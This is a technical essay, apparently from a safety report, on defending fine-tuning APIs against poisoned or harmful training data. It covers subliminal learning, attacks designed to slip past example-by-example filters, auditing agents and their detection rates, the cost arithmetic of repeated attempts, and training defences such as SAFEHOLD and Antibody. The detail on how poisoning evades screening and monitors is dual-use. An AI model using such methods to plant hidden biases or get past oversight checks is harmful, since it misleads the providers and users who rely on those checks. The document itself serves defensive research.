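Subliminal learning is harder for filters to catch, because the examples needn't contain any errors. Syla and Li describe a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote lists of random-looking numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists became much more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal. No list mentioned owls, and an expert checking any one of them would have found nothing to correct.

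Syla and Li explain this with sums of weak correlations. Take an instruction $s$, such as "you really love owls", and ask how much more probable it makes the reply $a_i$ to the message $u_i$:

$$\delta_i(s) = \log p(a_i \mid s, u_i) - \log p(a_i \mid u_i)$$

If $\delta_i$ is slightly positive on average, training on many such examples moves the model in roughly the same direction as the instruction would have. The derivation assumes that a model's log-probabilities have a fairly simple linear structure, which is only approximately true.

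As with the coin, an effect too small to see in one example can be clear in the total. Suppose $\delta_i$ averages 0.02 across examples, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 40,000 examples, the total averages 800, while chance variation has a standard deviation of only 200. Syla and Li conclude that a dataset audit has to consider aggregate effects as well as individual examples.

It is less clear how much this threatens a fine-tuning API. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, note that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's API, but they consider it fragile. In one of their tests, a Qwen model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training. With no system prompt, it did so in 13%, compared with 9% before training. The effect also weakened at very low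 and very high LoRA ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

A provider shouldn't rely on that fragility. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) changed how the student model was trained and got the effect in Llama models that had barely shown it before. Still, most of these experiments transmit simple preferences, so the effect is more worrying as a way a customer's model can pick up a hidden bias from someone else's data than as a way for an attacker to obtain weapons instructions.

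### How far the argument reaches

Davies and colleagues write that a defender who uses only pointwise monitors, which judge each example separately, "demonstrably cannot win". They designed their attack against filters without memory. But a provider can also compare examples, look at an account's earlier jobs or investigate the finished model with an auditing agent. Because training combines the examples, testing the finished model can reveal a pattern that no single example contained, if the tester asks the right question.

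The experiments by Davies and colleagues were also narrow. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, so each answer carried at most two bits of information, far less than written instructions would require. They argue that the method extends to free text but left testing this to future work. They also wrote that they did not believe theirs was the most practical attack, and that it therefore didn't raise the risk in the short term. Their result is a good reason not to rely on pointwise screening alone, but it is weak evidence about what attackers do.

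Knowing how a particular scheme works can make up for a lack of memory. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the institute's two datasets with harmless questions and told GPT-5 exactly how each scheme worked. GPT-5 removed all 1,035 planted examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. Real providers wouldn't have that description in advance, and the ordinary examples were plain multiple-choice questions, which may have made them easy to distinguish from the planted ones.

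### What dataset-level screening could add

Dataset-level screening judges the examples together, so it can take account of patterns across them. It doesn't require comparing every example with every other, which would take about 50 million comparisons for a file of 10,000 examples and 5 billion for one of 100,000. If a pattern is as strong as the 60% coin and the provider knows what to count, a random sample of 265 examples is enough, whatever the file's size.

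Sampling often misses rare examples. If 100 of the 100,000 examples in a file are bad, a sample of 265 has only a 23% chance of including any of them, and the provider would need to sample about 3,000 for a 95% chance. So it makes sense to keep running a low-compute classifier on every example and to add a joint test, which takes more compute, on a sample.

Tests that examine many examples together can fail too. Draganov and colleagues tried a filter that compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and a language-model judge that first read 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes. Both caught every example in a standard backdoor dataset. On the team's own files, which gave models a hidden bias in favor of a person, country or religion, no filter caught more than 6% of the examples, even when the researchers told the judge how the attack worked and what its target was.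 The basic filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so they did little better than guessing. Having another model rewrite every reply weakened the bias in most cases but didn't remove it.

Hu and colleagues had more success with SALVE, a method that looks for an instruction that would explain the file. It keeps the original model's weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for the system prompt $s$ that makes the customer's replies most probable:

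$$\min_{s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(a_i \mid s, u_i;\ \theta)$$

This is the usual fine-tuning loss, minimized by changing the instruction instead of the weights. Searching directly over words is difficult, so SALVE first learns a "soft prompt", 128 vectors that replace the words of a system prompt and that training can adjust gradually. To turn the vectors into sentences, it then asks the model to state its system prompt. The model often gives a generic reply, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it extends four partial prompts with 16 candidate sentences each, scores the 64 resulting prompts on the same 256 training examples and keeps the best four.

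On files of 10,000 number lists from teacher models with a strong preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven common alternatives never did. The true instruction would have cut the average loss from 0.523 to 0.410, so anyone who knew what to test for could have detected the pattern. SALVE's contribution was to find what to test for. It also worked on preference data selected to make models flattering or malicious, in at least some runs for almost every model. On randomly chosen preference data, it nearly always returned a generic prompt, which suggests that it produces few false positives.

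A provider can review a sentence more easily than a score. For example, an insurer's file might produce an instruction to summarize claims politely, which a reviewer could approve in seconds. But Hu and colleagues studied only datasets built to carry a hidden effect, and they warn that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect. In a real attack, that effect could be the harmless task the customer claims to be training for.

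Other methods estimate what an example would do to the model instead of judging its text. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) finds the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery, by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't. Measuring how far training data pushes the model along that direction predicted which datasets would instill the trait, and it picked out some examples that a language-model judge had missed. The method scores one example at a time, but the scores can be added up across a file because they measure the effect on the model. The provider has to name the trait first. In *GradShield* (2026), OpenAI's moderation scores failed to separate an implicitly harmful dataset from harmless ones, while a score for the harm an example does in fine-tuning was generally higher for the harmful datasets.

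For small files, SALVE's search takes more compute than the fine-tuning itself. Its 12 rounds of 64 candidates, each scored on 256 examples, require 196,608 scoring passes, plus the work of learning the soft prompt. A training pass takes roughly three times as much compute as a scoring pass, so three epochs on 10,000 examples take about as much as 90,000 scoring passes, less than half as much as the search. For a file of a million examples, the same search would add only about 2% to the compute for training. A weaker pattern would need a larger scoring batch, though. By the same arithmetic as for the coin, a pattern half as strong needs about four times as many examples.

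## What does it cost to attack, and what does it cost to defend?

None of the screening methods described so far catches every harmful job, and a customer whose job fails can usually submit another. This seems to favor the attacker heavily, because the attacker needs only one success while the provider has to stop every attempt. Security specialists have made this argument for decades, though some have disputed it. For a fine-tuning API, the size of the attacker's advantage depends mostly on what each attempt costs and on what the provider can still do after a harmful job gets through.

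### "Lucky once" and "lucky always"

The best-known version of the claim comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. In October 1984 it bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton during the Conservative Party's annual conference. The bomb killed five people but not its main target, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. According to the text in Mac Eoin's *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, the IRA then told the government "we only have to be lucky once" and "you will have to be lucky always".

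Software specialists came to describe bugs in much the same way. In LinuxSecurity's *An Interview with Gary McGraw, Co-author of Exploiting Software*, McGraw said that attackers need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to find and remove them all. O'Reilly's contents listing for a programming handbook by Howard and LeBlanc includes the principle that the defender must defend all points, while the attacker can choose the weakest.

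In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson supported the claim with arithmetic. He imagined Paddy, an IRA member trying to break into a British Army computer, and Brian, whose job is to stop him. The computer's software has a million bugs, and each would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. Someone who tests for $h$ hours can therefore expect to find $10^6 \times h/10^9$ bugs, or one every thousand hours.

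Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing, so he finds 10,000 bugs. Those are only 1% of the total, so there is a 1% chance that they include Paddy's, and Brian will probably lose despite having ten thousand times Paddy's resources. Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't match the hours he states, and the corrected figures used here make his argument stronger.

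Anderson saw possible ways around this problem. A single fix, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs, or engineers might make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely. Both ideas have rough equivalents in fine-tuning. A provider can't list every harmful dataset, but it might change the training so that many kinds of harmful data do less damage, or offer fine-tuning for fewer models and purposes.

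The talk behind this paper became so well known that some people date the field of security economics from it, though Anderson wrote in *Security Economics* that the real story was more complicated.

### The attacker has to be lucky too

The Brighton bomber's luck ran out as well. Patrick Magee had checked into the hotel under a false name about four weeks before the conference and hidden a bomb with a long-delay timer. He left a partial palm print on the registration card, and in January 1985 police matched it to prints from an earlier arrest. That June, officers following another IRA member saw him meet Magee. They arrested both men and three others, and found a list of planned bombings. One of the bombs was already in a London hotel, where police disabled it.

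Bejtlich (2009) argued more generally, in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, that a defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder to start responding, and that an intrusion leaves more signs as it spreads to more systems. Bejtlich's main caveat was that the defender has to be able to see the signs, which is often difficult for security teams that don't own the computers they protect. A fine-tuning provider is much better placed to see them because everything happens on its own machines.

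Other critics object to treating security as all or nothing. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, argues that defenders are winning as long as an undetected attack costs more than it yields. Monitoring helps even when it prevents nothing directly, because attackers have to spend time and skill avoiding it. Zeltser, in *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*, calls the usual claim "incorrect and counterproductive" and urges defenders to use the advantages of their position.

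If the provider notices each harmful conversation with probability $w$, the attacker's chance of getting through $k$ of them unnoticed is $(1-w)^k$. When $w$ is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 conversations and 5% for 300.

An attacker who needs only one conversation has a 99% chance of succeeding. TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) acknowledges that intruders are harder to detect when they stay briefly and take little, but counts both as good for the defence. That is reasonable for stolen data, where taking less usually does less harm, but less reassuring for a fine-tuned model, because one correct answer about a weapon could do more harm than a thousand abusive messages.

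### How quickly repeated attempts add up

Suppose each harmful job gets past the provider's checks with probability $q$, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability $1-q$, and $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(n) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

Tests of auditing agents give a realistic value of $q$. An auditing agent is a language model that uses tools to investigate a fine-tuning job and give it a risk score. The best one in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* by Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had a detection rate of 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, so $q = 1 - 0.562 = 0.438$. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 44% with one attempt, 68% with two, 82% with three and 94% with five.

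The provider's chances look equally poor if many attackers try once each. At a detection rate of 56.2%, the chance of catching all of ten harmful jobs is $0.562^{10}$, or 0.3%. To raise that chance to 90%, the provider would need a detection rate of about 99%.

### What one success costs

These probabilities don't include the cost of each attempt. Let $E$ be the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success. The attacker makes one attempt and, with probability $1-q$, fails and has to start again. So $E = 1 + (1-q)E$, which gives $E = 1/q$. With $q = 0.438$, that is about 2.3 attempts.

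Each attempt costs $c$ for the fine-tuning job. If the provider closes the account after every failure, each attempt also costs $a$ for a fresh account. The expected cost of one success is therefore

$$\frac{c+a}{q}$$

The table uses $c = \$120$, the average price of a job in Egler and colleagues' experiments. The column for $q = 0.05$ assumes a much better defence that catches 95% of harmful jobs.

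| Cost of a fresh account | Expected cost if 43.8% of jobs pass | Expected cost if 5% pass |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $274 | $2,400 |
| $100 | about $500 | $4,400 |
| $1,000 | about $2,560 | $22,400 |

Better detection and more expensive accounts reinforce each other. Each extra dollar on the price of an account adds $2.28 to the expected cost of a successful attack when 43.8% of harmful jobs pass detection, and $20 when 5% pass. Identity checks are one way to make new accounts more expensive.

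The price of the job is a much weaker deterrent. Qi and colleagues' ten-example job cost less than $0.20. If accounts were free, a success at that price would cost less than 50 cents on average. Providers also tend not to charge for jobs that fail their checks, so the attacker pays the job price $c$ only once and the expected cost falls to $c + a/q$. For a $120 job and $1,000 accounts, that is about $2,400 instead of $2,560, so a provider with expensive accounts can refund failed jobs without making attacks much cheaper.

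Outcomes also vary widely around the average. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a "novice" attacker as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. At $1,120 per attempt, a novice near that limit could afford 26 attempts and would have a 74% chance of at least one success if only 5% of harmful jobs pass. Someone with $5,000 could afford four attempts and would have a 19% chance.

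Whether such sums deter attackers depends on what the model is worth to them. Gaynor warns that a defence designed for amateurs will fail against an intelligence service. For most attackers, though, that value also depends on the alternatives. Few people would pay $22,400 for answers that an open-weight model could give almost as well for a few dollars. Once attacking the API costs far more than using an open-weight model, raising the cost further mainly protects whatever the provider's model can do that open-weight models can't.

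### Counting the attacker's time

Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by how much time they make an attacker spend. Their example involves a general AI assistant and no fine-tuning, but much of the method carries over to fine-tuning APIs. A red team, a group paid to attack a system so that its developer can fix it, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each member has gotten answered after each hour of work.

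Closing accounts during this test would slow the red team down and make the results erratic. So the developer leaves the accounts open, tells members when it would have banned them, and adds time to their recorded total for each ban. It estimates how much time to add from another test, in which a separate team tries to get around the identity checks.

To turn time into risk, Clymer and colleagues start with the number of people per year who make a serious attempt to cause harm, $N$, and the average damage if they succeed, $D$. They also need $f(t)$, the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying, and $p(t)$, the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. The expected damage per year is

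$$R = N D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

Safeguards reduce an attacker's chance of success by making the attack take longer. Suppose someone needs 200 answers and asks for ten a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the same person needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then.

In fine-tuning, the attacker spends most of this time in advance. Once the fine-tuning succeeds, the attacker can get the 200th answer as easily as the first, whereas an attacker who has to find a new trick for every few requests keeps spending time throughout. A defence that delays the first answer by 40 days may therefore not slow the attacker after that, unless the provider also watches how customers use the model.

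### Why real attempts don't follow the formula

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are, so it can overstate or understate the attacker's chance of success. Suppose half of all harmful datasets pass the checks 80% of the time and the other half pass 7.6% of the time. The average is still 43.8%. But an attacker who picks a dataset at random and keeps resubmitting it has a 66% chance of success after five attempts, not the formula's 94%, because a dataset from the second half will usually keep failing.

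Resubmitting the same file raises the chance above 44% only if the checks can give a different verdict the next time. Language models aren't consistent enough to rule that out, and Egler and colleagues' agent gave different scores in different audits of the same model. But a provider can store its verdict on each file and apply it to later copies and near copies, so the attacker can't get a different result just by resubmitting.

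An adaptive attacker chooses datasets that are likely to pass. If those datasets pass 80% of the time, the attacker has an 80% chance of succeeding on the first attempt and a 96% chance of succeeding within two. At $1,120 per attempt, the expected cost of a success falls from about $2,560 to $1,400. Egler and colleagues' detection rate of 56.2% is an average over eight kinds of attack, so it is a poor guide to how often a provider would catch this attacker. The lowest of the eight rates would be a better guide, but even that could overstate detection if the attacker finds a ninth kind.

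Attackers also learn from failed attempts. If an attacker's chance of passing is 20% on the first attempt, 40% on the second and 60% on the third, the chance of at least one success in three is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$, or 81%. If the chance of passing stayed at 20%, it would be 49%. Vague rejection messages slow this learning but don't stop it.

Attackers can also learn from each other. If a method takes $F$ dollars' worth of work to develop and $m$ people use it, the development cost per person is $F/m$. For a method that costs $20,000 to develop and is used by a hundred people, that is $200 each. Clymer and colleagues expect people who intend no harm to find and share ways around safeguards, which others can then misuse. Their risk formula nevertheless treats each person's attempt to cause harm as independent. They acknowledge that some of the formula's assumptions are false, but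 argue that a developer can compensate with cautious estimates.

Their hypothetical developer keeps testing after release, pays rewards for reported evasions, and retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the evasions it has found. It also buys evasions on black markets if the price drops below what a novice might conceivably pay. A falling price would also give a fine-tuning provider evidence that attacks were getting easier.

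### One success, many uses

One success gives the attacker a working model, and the cost of getting it spreads over everything they do with it. If the provider notices each harmful conversation with probability $w$ and then withdraws the model, the model lasts for $1/w$ conversations on average. The expected cost per harmful conversation is therefore

$$w \cdot \frac{c+a}{q}$$

With $1,000 accounts and $q = 0.438$, the attacker's cost per conversation is about $26 if the provider notices 1% of harmful conversations and $256 if it notices 10%. If the provider never monitors conversations, this cost falls towards zero as the attacker keeps using the model. A provider that already catches half of harmful jobs can therefore gain more from modest monitoring than from slightly better screening.

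A provider also needs to act quickly on what it notices. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer allows itself a month to respond when its safeguards start to fail. In one of their simulations, risk exceeded the acceptable level about three months after a universal way around the safeguards appeared, because attackers still needed months to act on the answers. They note that a month would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days. The provider of a fine-tuned model should be able to respond faster, since it can switch off one customer's model without affecting anyone else's.

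### What false alarms cost the provider

The provider's main difficulty is that harmful jobs are probably rare. Suppose 10 jobs in 10,000 are harmful. With a detection rate of 56.2%, the provider catches about 6 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs. Only about 5% of its alarms are real. In general, if a share $b$ of jobs is harmful, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, then

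$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

This is Bayes' theorem, and $b$ is the base rate, which people tend to ignore. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

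Axelsson applied the same reasoning to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, leave about 20 suspicious records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

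False alarms affect how people respond to real ones. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but he cited studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. He also mentioned old security lore that the best time to break into a building is during normal operation, when the guards are used to false alarms.

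A fine-tuning provider's position is easier in one respect, because it can hold a job while someone reviews it. If each review takes a specialist two hours at $100 an hour, reviewing 106 alarms would cost $21,200. If the 10,000 jobs brought in $120 each, that would be less than 2% of the revenue, not counting the cost of running the audits. On these assumptions the provider could afford the reviews, but about 100 honest customers would have to wait for them. If it rejected every flagged job without a review, those customers would join the ones who already complain about false rejections.

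Reducing false positives would usually raise the share of alarms that are real more than catching more attacks would. In this example, perfect detection would raise the share from 5% to only 9%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 10%. Lowering the alarm threshold would make the share much smaller. At a false positive rate of 5%, Egler and colleagues' agent caught 60.1% of harmful jobs instead of 56.2%. The provider would have 500 false alarms instead of 100, and the attacker's expected cost would rise by only about $250 with $1,000 accounts.

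For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06%, and it would be hard even to show that a detector had achieved this. Egler and colleagues' 1% rate comes from 100 audits of five harmless models, so one more or one fewer false alarm would change it substantially. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than 0.06%, a provider would need to audit about 5,000 harmless jobs without a false alarm.

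The base rate is a guess. If only one job in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real; if 100 in 10,000 were, 36% would be. The base rate also depends on whether we count jobs or conversations. An attacker's one harmful job may be among thousands of jobs, but their harmful conversations may be among many millions, so a false positive rate that is tolerable for jobs could be unworkable for conversations.

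### What to do with an alarm that is probably false

Even if only 5% of flagged jobs are harmful, an alarm is informative, because a flagged job is about 50 times as likely to be harmful as a job picked at random. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for computer networks: acting on every alarm is expensive, and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before acting. Waiting is fairly safe for a fine-tuning provider until it releases the model, because the customer can't use it yet, but much less safe afterwards.

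The provider should sometimes block a job that is probably harmless. With 100 false alarms for every 5.6 correct ones, blocking every flagged job makes sense if releasing a harmful model would do more than about 18 times as much damage as wrongly turning away a customer. The damage would plainly be that large for a model that could give real help with a biological weapon, but probably not for one that only writes crude jokes.

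However, the provider may not weigh false alarms and missed attacks fairly. It loses the business of the customers it turns away, while strangers may suffer most of the damage from a harmful model. Anderson described the same problem in banking. American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a cash machine withdrawal was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, and the banks there grew careless. The American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. By the same logic, a provider that faces no liability for its customers' models will probably tolerate too many missed attacks.

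A second audit of each flagged job would help if its errors were independent of the first audit's. Both audits would then flag about three of the 10 harmful jobs and only one of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about three quarters of the jobs flagged twice would be harmful. But if the provider released every job that passed either audit, it would miss seven harmful jobs instead of four. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. Some of the harmless jobs that Egler and colleagues' agent flagged had slightly weakened the model's refusals, and a second audit might well find the same weakness.

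### When extra layers help

Providers can also combine different kinds of checks and stop a job if any of them raises an alarm. Suppose a data screen misses 50% of harmful jobs, a test of the finished model misses 40%, and a monitor of the model in use misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.06$$

At $1,120 per attempt and a 6% pass rate, an attacker would spend about $18,700 on average for each success. This estimate ignores anything the attacker gains before the monitor reacts.

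If the layers tend to miss the same jobs, they could catch far fewer than independent layers would. In the extreme case, every job that the monitor misses also gets past the other two, so 30% get through and the expected cost falls to about $3,700. The data screen and the test would then add nothing to the detection rate. The layers could also catch more than independent ones would. If each were good at catching what the others miss, the three together could in principle miss nothing, even with the same individual miss rates.

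Layers of defense that look for the same things are likely to miss the same attacks. Microsoft's two published checks, for example, cover the same four types of harm. Fraud isn't one of them, so a job that teaches a model to help with fraud could pass both. If a provider uses the same classifier to screen the training data and to grade the finished model's answers, the classifier could miss the same kind of harmful text both times. A check on the customer's identity uses different evidence, so it should be less likely to fail in the same cases.

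Each layer also adds false alarms. If all three have a false positive rate of 1% and flag different harmless jobs, the provider gets about 300 false alarms per 10,000 jobs instead of 100. If the layers also miss the same attacks, the provider gets the extra false alarms without catching more attacks than one layer would.

Axelsson listed as an open question how to ensure that combining security measures doesn't lower a system's overall security. Extra information can do harm even within a single layer. When Egler and colleagues gave one version of their agent a tool that summarized the whole dataset, its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 47.7% to 4.2%. Adding the ability to run Python code then raised it to 56.2%. Extra tools also raised the risk scores of some harmless jobs, and with only 100 harmless audits, a few high scores are enough to raise the threshold and change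 the result.

A provider therefore can't calculate the strength of its defences by multiplying the miss rates it measured separately for each layer. It has to run the same harmful jobs through every layer and count how many get past all of them. Those jobs have to include some from a red team that knows how each layer works.

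## Can training be changed so that harmful data does less damage?

The customer of a fine-tuning API chooses the data, but the provider runs the training and can add examples of its own, change the loss, limit how far the weights move or make some examples count for less. Several research groups have used this control to train models on partly harmful data so that the models keep most of their refusals. The methods do well in the groups' own tests, but nearly all of these tests use openly harmful examples, so there is far less evidence about data that looks harmless.

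Unlike screening, changing the training doesn't require the provider to decide whether a customer is malicious. An honest customer may lose the whole model if a screen wrongly flags the job, whereas a training defence that misjudges a harmless example usually just makes the model learn less from it.

Most of the studies report a harmful score and a task accuracy. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious questions that a moderation model classifies as harmful. Task accuracy measures how well the model learned what an honest customer wanted. The harmful score means little without the task accuracy, because a provider could keep it low by not training the model at all.

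### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest method is to add examples of refusals to the customer's data. With $D_c$ for the customer's examples, $D_s$ for the provider's safety examples and $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ for the loss on one prompt and reply, training minimizes

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell_\theta(x,y)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in D_s}\ell_\theta(x,y)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the safety examples get. Harmful examples still push the model towards compliance, but the safety examples counteract this.

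Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, developed a version called SAFEHOLD that needs only eight harmful requests and one standard refusal. Before training, the provider records the original model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to each request. At every training step, it then minimizes

$$L_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{first}} + L_{\text{refusal}}$$

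$L_{\text{first}}$ measures how far the first-token probabilities have moved from the recorded ones, and $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is the ordinary loss on the whole refusal. The last term matters because a model can begin to refuse and then comply anyway. In a model trained on harmful data, Tian and colleagues found 32 requests for which the probability of opening with a refusal was above 90%, and the model went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them.

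The SAFEHOLD defence was tested on five models of 3 to 8 billion weights, trained on 300 examples, all harmful. Without a defence, the models complied with 95% of harmful coding requests on average. With SAFEHOLD, they complied with 23%, compared with about 47% under the best of five rival defences. SAFEHOLD rarely made the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Still, a model that complies with nearly a quarter of harmful requests is useful to an attacker, who can rephrase the ones it refuses. The models also wrote better code than they did after undefended training, which shows that they kept old skills. Because the training data included no harmless task, the result doesn't show that they could learn a customer's new task.

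### Staying near the safe starting point

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternated between the two kinds of data instead of mixing them. Training runs for some steps on safety examples, then for some steps on the customer's, and so on. When they spent too few steps on the safety examples, training became unstable and the model less safe. They therefore added a proximal term, a penalty for moving away from the weights $w_{\text{prev}}$ that the previous phase ended with. In the usual form of such a term, each phase minimizes

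$$f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the loss on that phase's data and a larger $\rho$ keeps the weights closer. Lisa reduced the damage from harmful data without losing accuracy on four tasks, and later studies often use it as a baseline.

Keeping a model's weights close to their original values is a weak guarantee of safety. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting its distance from the original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%. Learning a harmless task moved the weights more than twice as far. A distance limit still lets the weights move in any direction, and a model with billions of weights has many possible settings at the same distance from the original, some safe and some not.

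Blocking a few known harmful directions is unlikely to work. Lu and colleagues restricted training to a tiny, randomly chosen set of directions, and the training still restored harmful behavior in every trial. A provider can also freeze the layers that matter most for refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that freezing helps over some range of accidental contamination, but not against an attacker who chooses the share of harmful data.

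### How Antibody prepares the model

Ordinary training weights every example in a batch equally, so an example's influence on the model depends on its gradient, which measures how steeply its loss changes as the model's parameters change. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of harmful examples by making their gradients small before the customer's data arrives, and then giving those examples less weight during training.

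For the preparation, the provider needs a set of harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues used 4,972, each paired with a refusal, with a compliant answer and with a generic refusal that would suit any harmful request. They trained the model to minimize

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda_t L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + 0.05\,L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta_{\text{pert}})$$

The first term is the loss on the ordinary refusals. The second measures how much a small change to the weights could help the model learn the compliant answers:

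$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

Here $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on the compliant answers, and $\phi$ is any set of weights within a small distance $\rho$ of the current ones. Suppose $L_{\text{harm}}$ is 5.0 now. If it could fall to 3.0 nearby, $L_{\text{sharp}}$ is 2.0, and a few harmful examples could quickly change the model. If it could fall only to 4.9, $L_{\text{sharp}}$ is 0.1, and the loss is so flat that harmful examples would change the model much more slowly. Nobody can check every nearby $\phi$, so Antibody estimates the lowest nearby loss by taking a single step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers $L_{\text{harm}}$ fastest. It also recalculates $\lambda_t$ at every training step and sets it to zero when the refusal training alone flattens the slope enough.

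The third term trains the model to still give a generic refusal after one simulated harmful step, which moves the weights to $\theta_{\text{pert}}$. This protects the second stage, which relies on the model's tendency to refuse.

### How Antibody weighs each example

When the customer's data arrives, the provider asks of each example which is more likely from the current model, the customer's reply $y_i$ or a generic refusal $y_r$. The example's score is

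$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. A softmax then turns the scores in a batch of $B$ examples into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Nguyen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1. For example, if a batch has three harmless examples that score 2 and a harmful one that scores −2, Antibody gives each harmless example a weight of about 33% and the harmful one 0.6%, whereas ordinary training would give each example 25%. The program recalculates the scores for every batch, and as the model learns the customer's task, the harmless scores rise and the gap widens.

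Because the weights are relative, they can't help when everything in a batch is harmful. If all four examples score −2, each gets a weight of 25%, as in ordinary training, and only the preparation still protects the model. Nguyen and colleagues tested files that were at most a quarter harmful. Data screening can help with mostly harmful files, since a file full of openly harmful requests is the easiest to reject. A provider could also log the weights and review any job in which many examples get weights near zero.

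The formula can also disadvantage honest customers. A harmless example that scores 5 gets 20 times the weight of one that scores 2, perhaps only because the model already assigns its reply a high probability. Unusual examples, which a customer may most want the model to learn, can then have little effect on training.

### What Antibody achieved

Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody on Llama-2-7B with four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST2), sorting news articles by topic (AGNEWS), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and following general instructions (AlpacaEval). For the first three, the customer's file had 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, and training ran for 20 epochs. They compared Antibody with ordinary training, Lisa, and two defences that only prepare the model before fine-tuning, Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine trains the model to refuse even when its internal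 signals are disturbed. Booster penalizes the progress that one simulated step of harmful training would make, much like Antibody's second term.

| Method | Harmful score, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Mean harmful score, four tasks | Mean accuracy, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9% | 10.9% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Vaccine | 23.6% | 11.7% | 40.9% | 60.0% |
| Lisa | 5.9% | 9.2% | 15.3% | 61.0% |
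| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% | 19.0% | 65.2% |
| Antibody | 1.2% | 15.1% | 7.0% | 63.5% |

Antibody's harmful score averaged 7.0% but varied widely between tasks. It was below 1.5% on three of them but 24.2% on AlpacaEval, where Lisa's was 11.4%. Of the four tasks, AlpacaEval is the closest to what a general assistant does. The AlpacaEval model also trained for 100 epochs instead of 20. Longer training probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because Antibody's score on GSM8K stayed below 10% even after 100 epochs. Nguyen and colleagues ran AlpacaEval only once and the other tasks three times.

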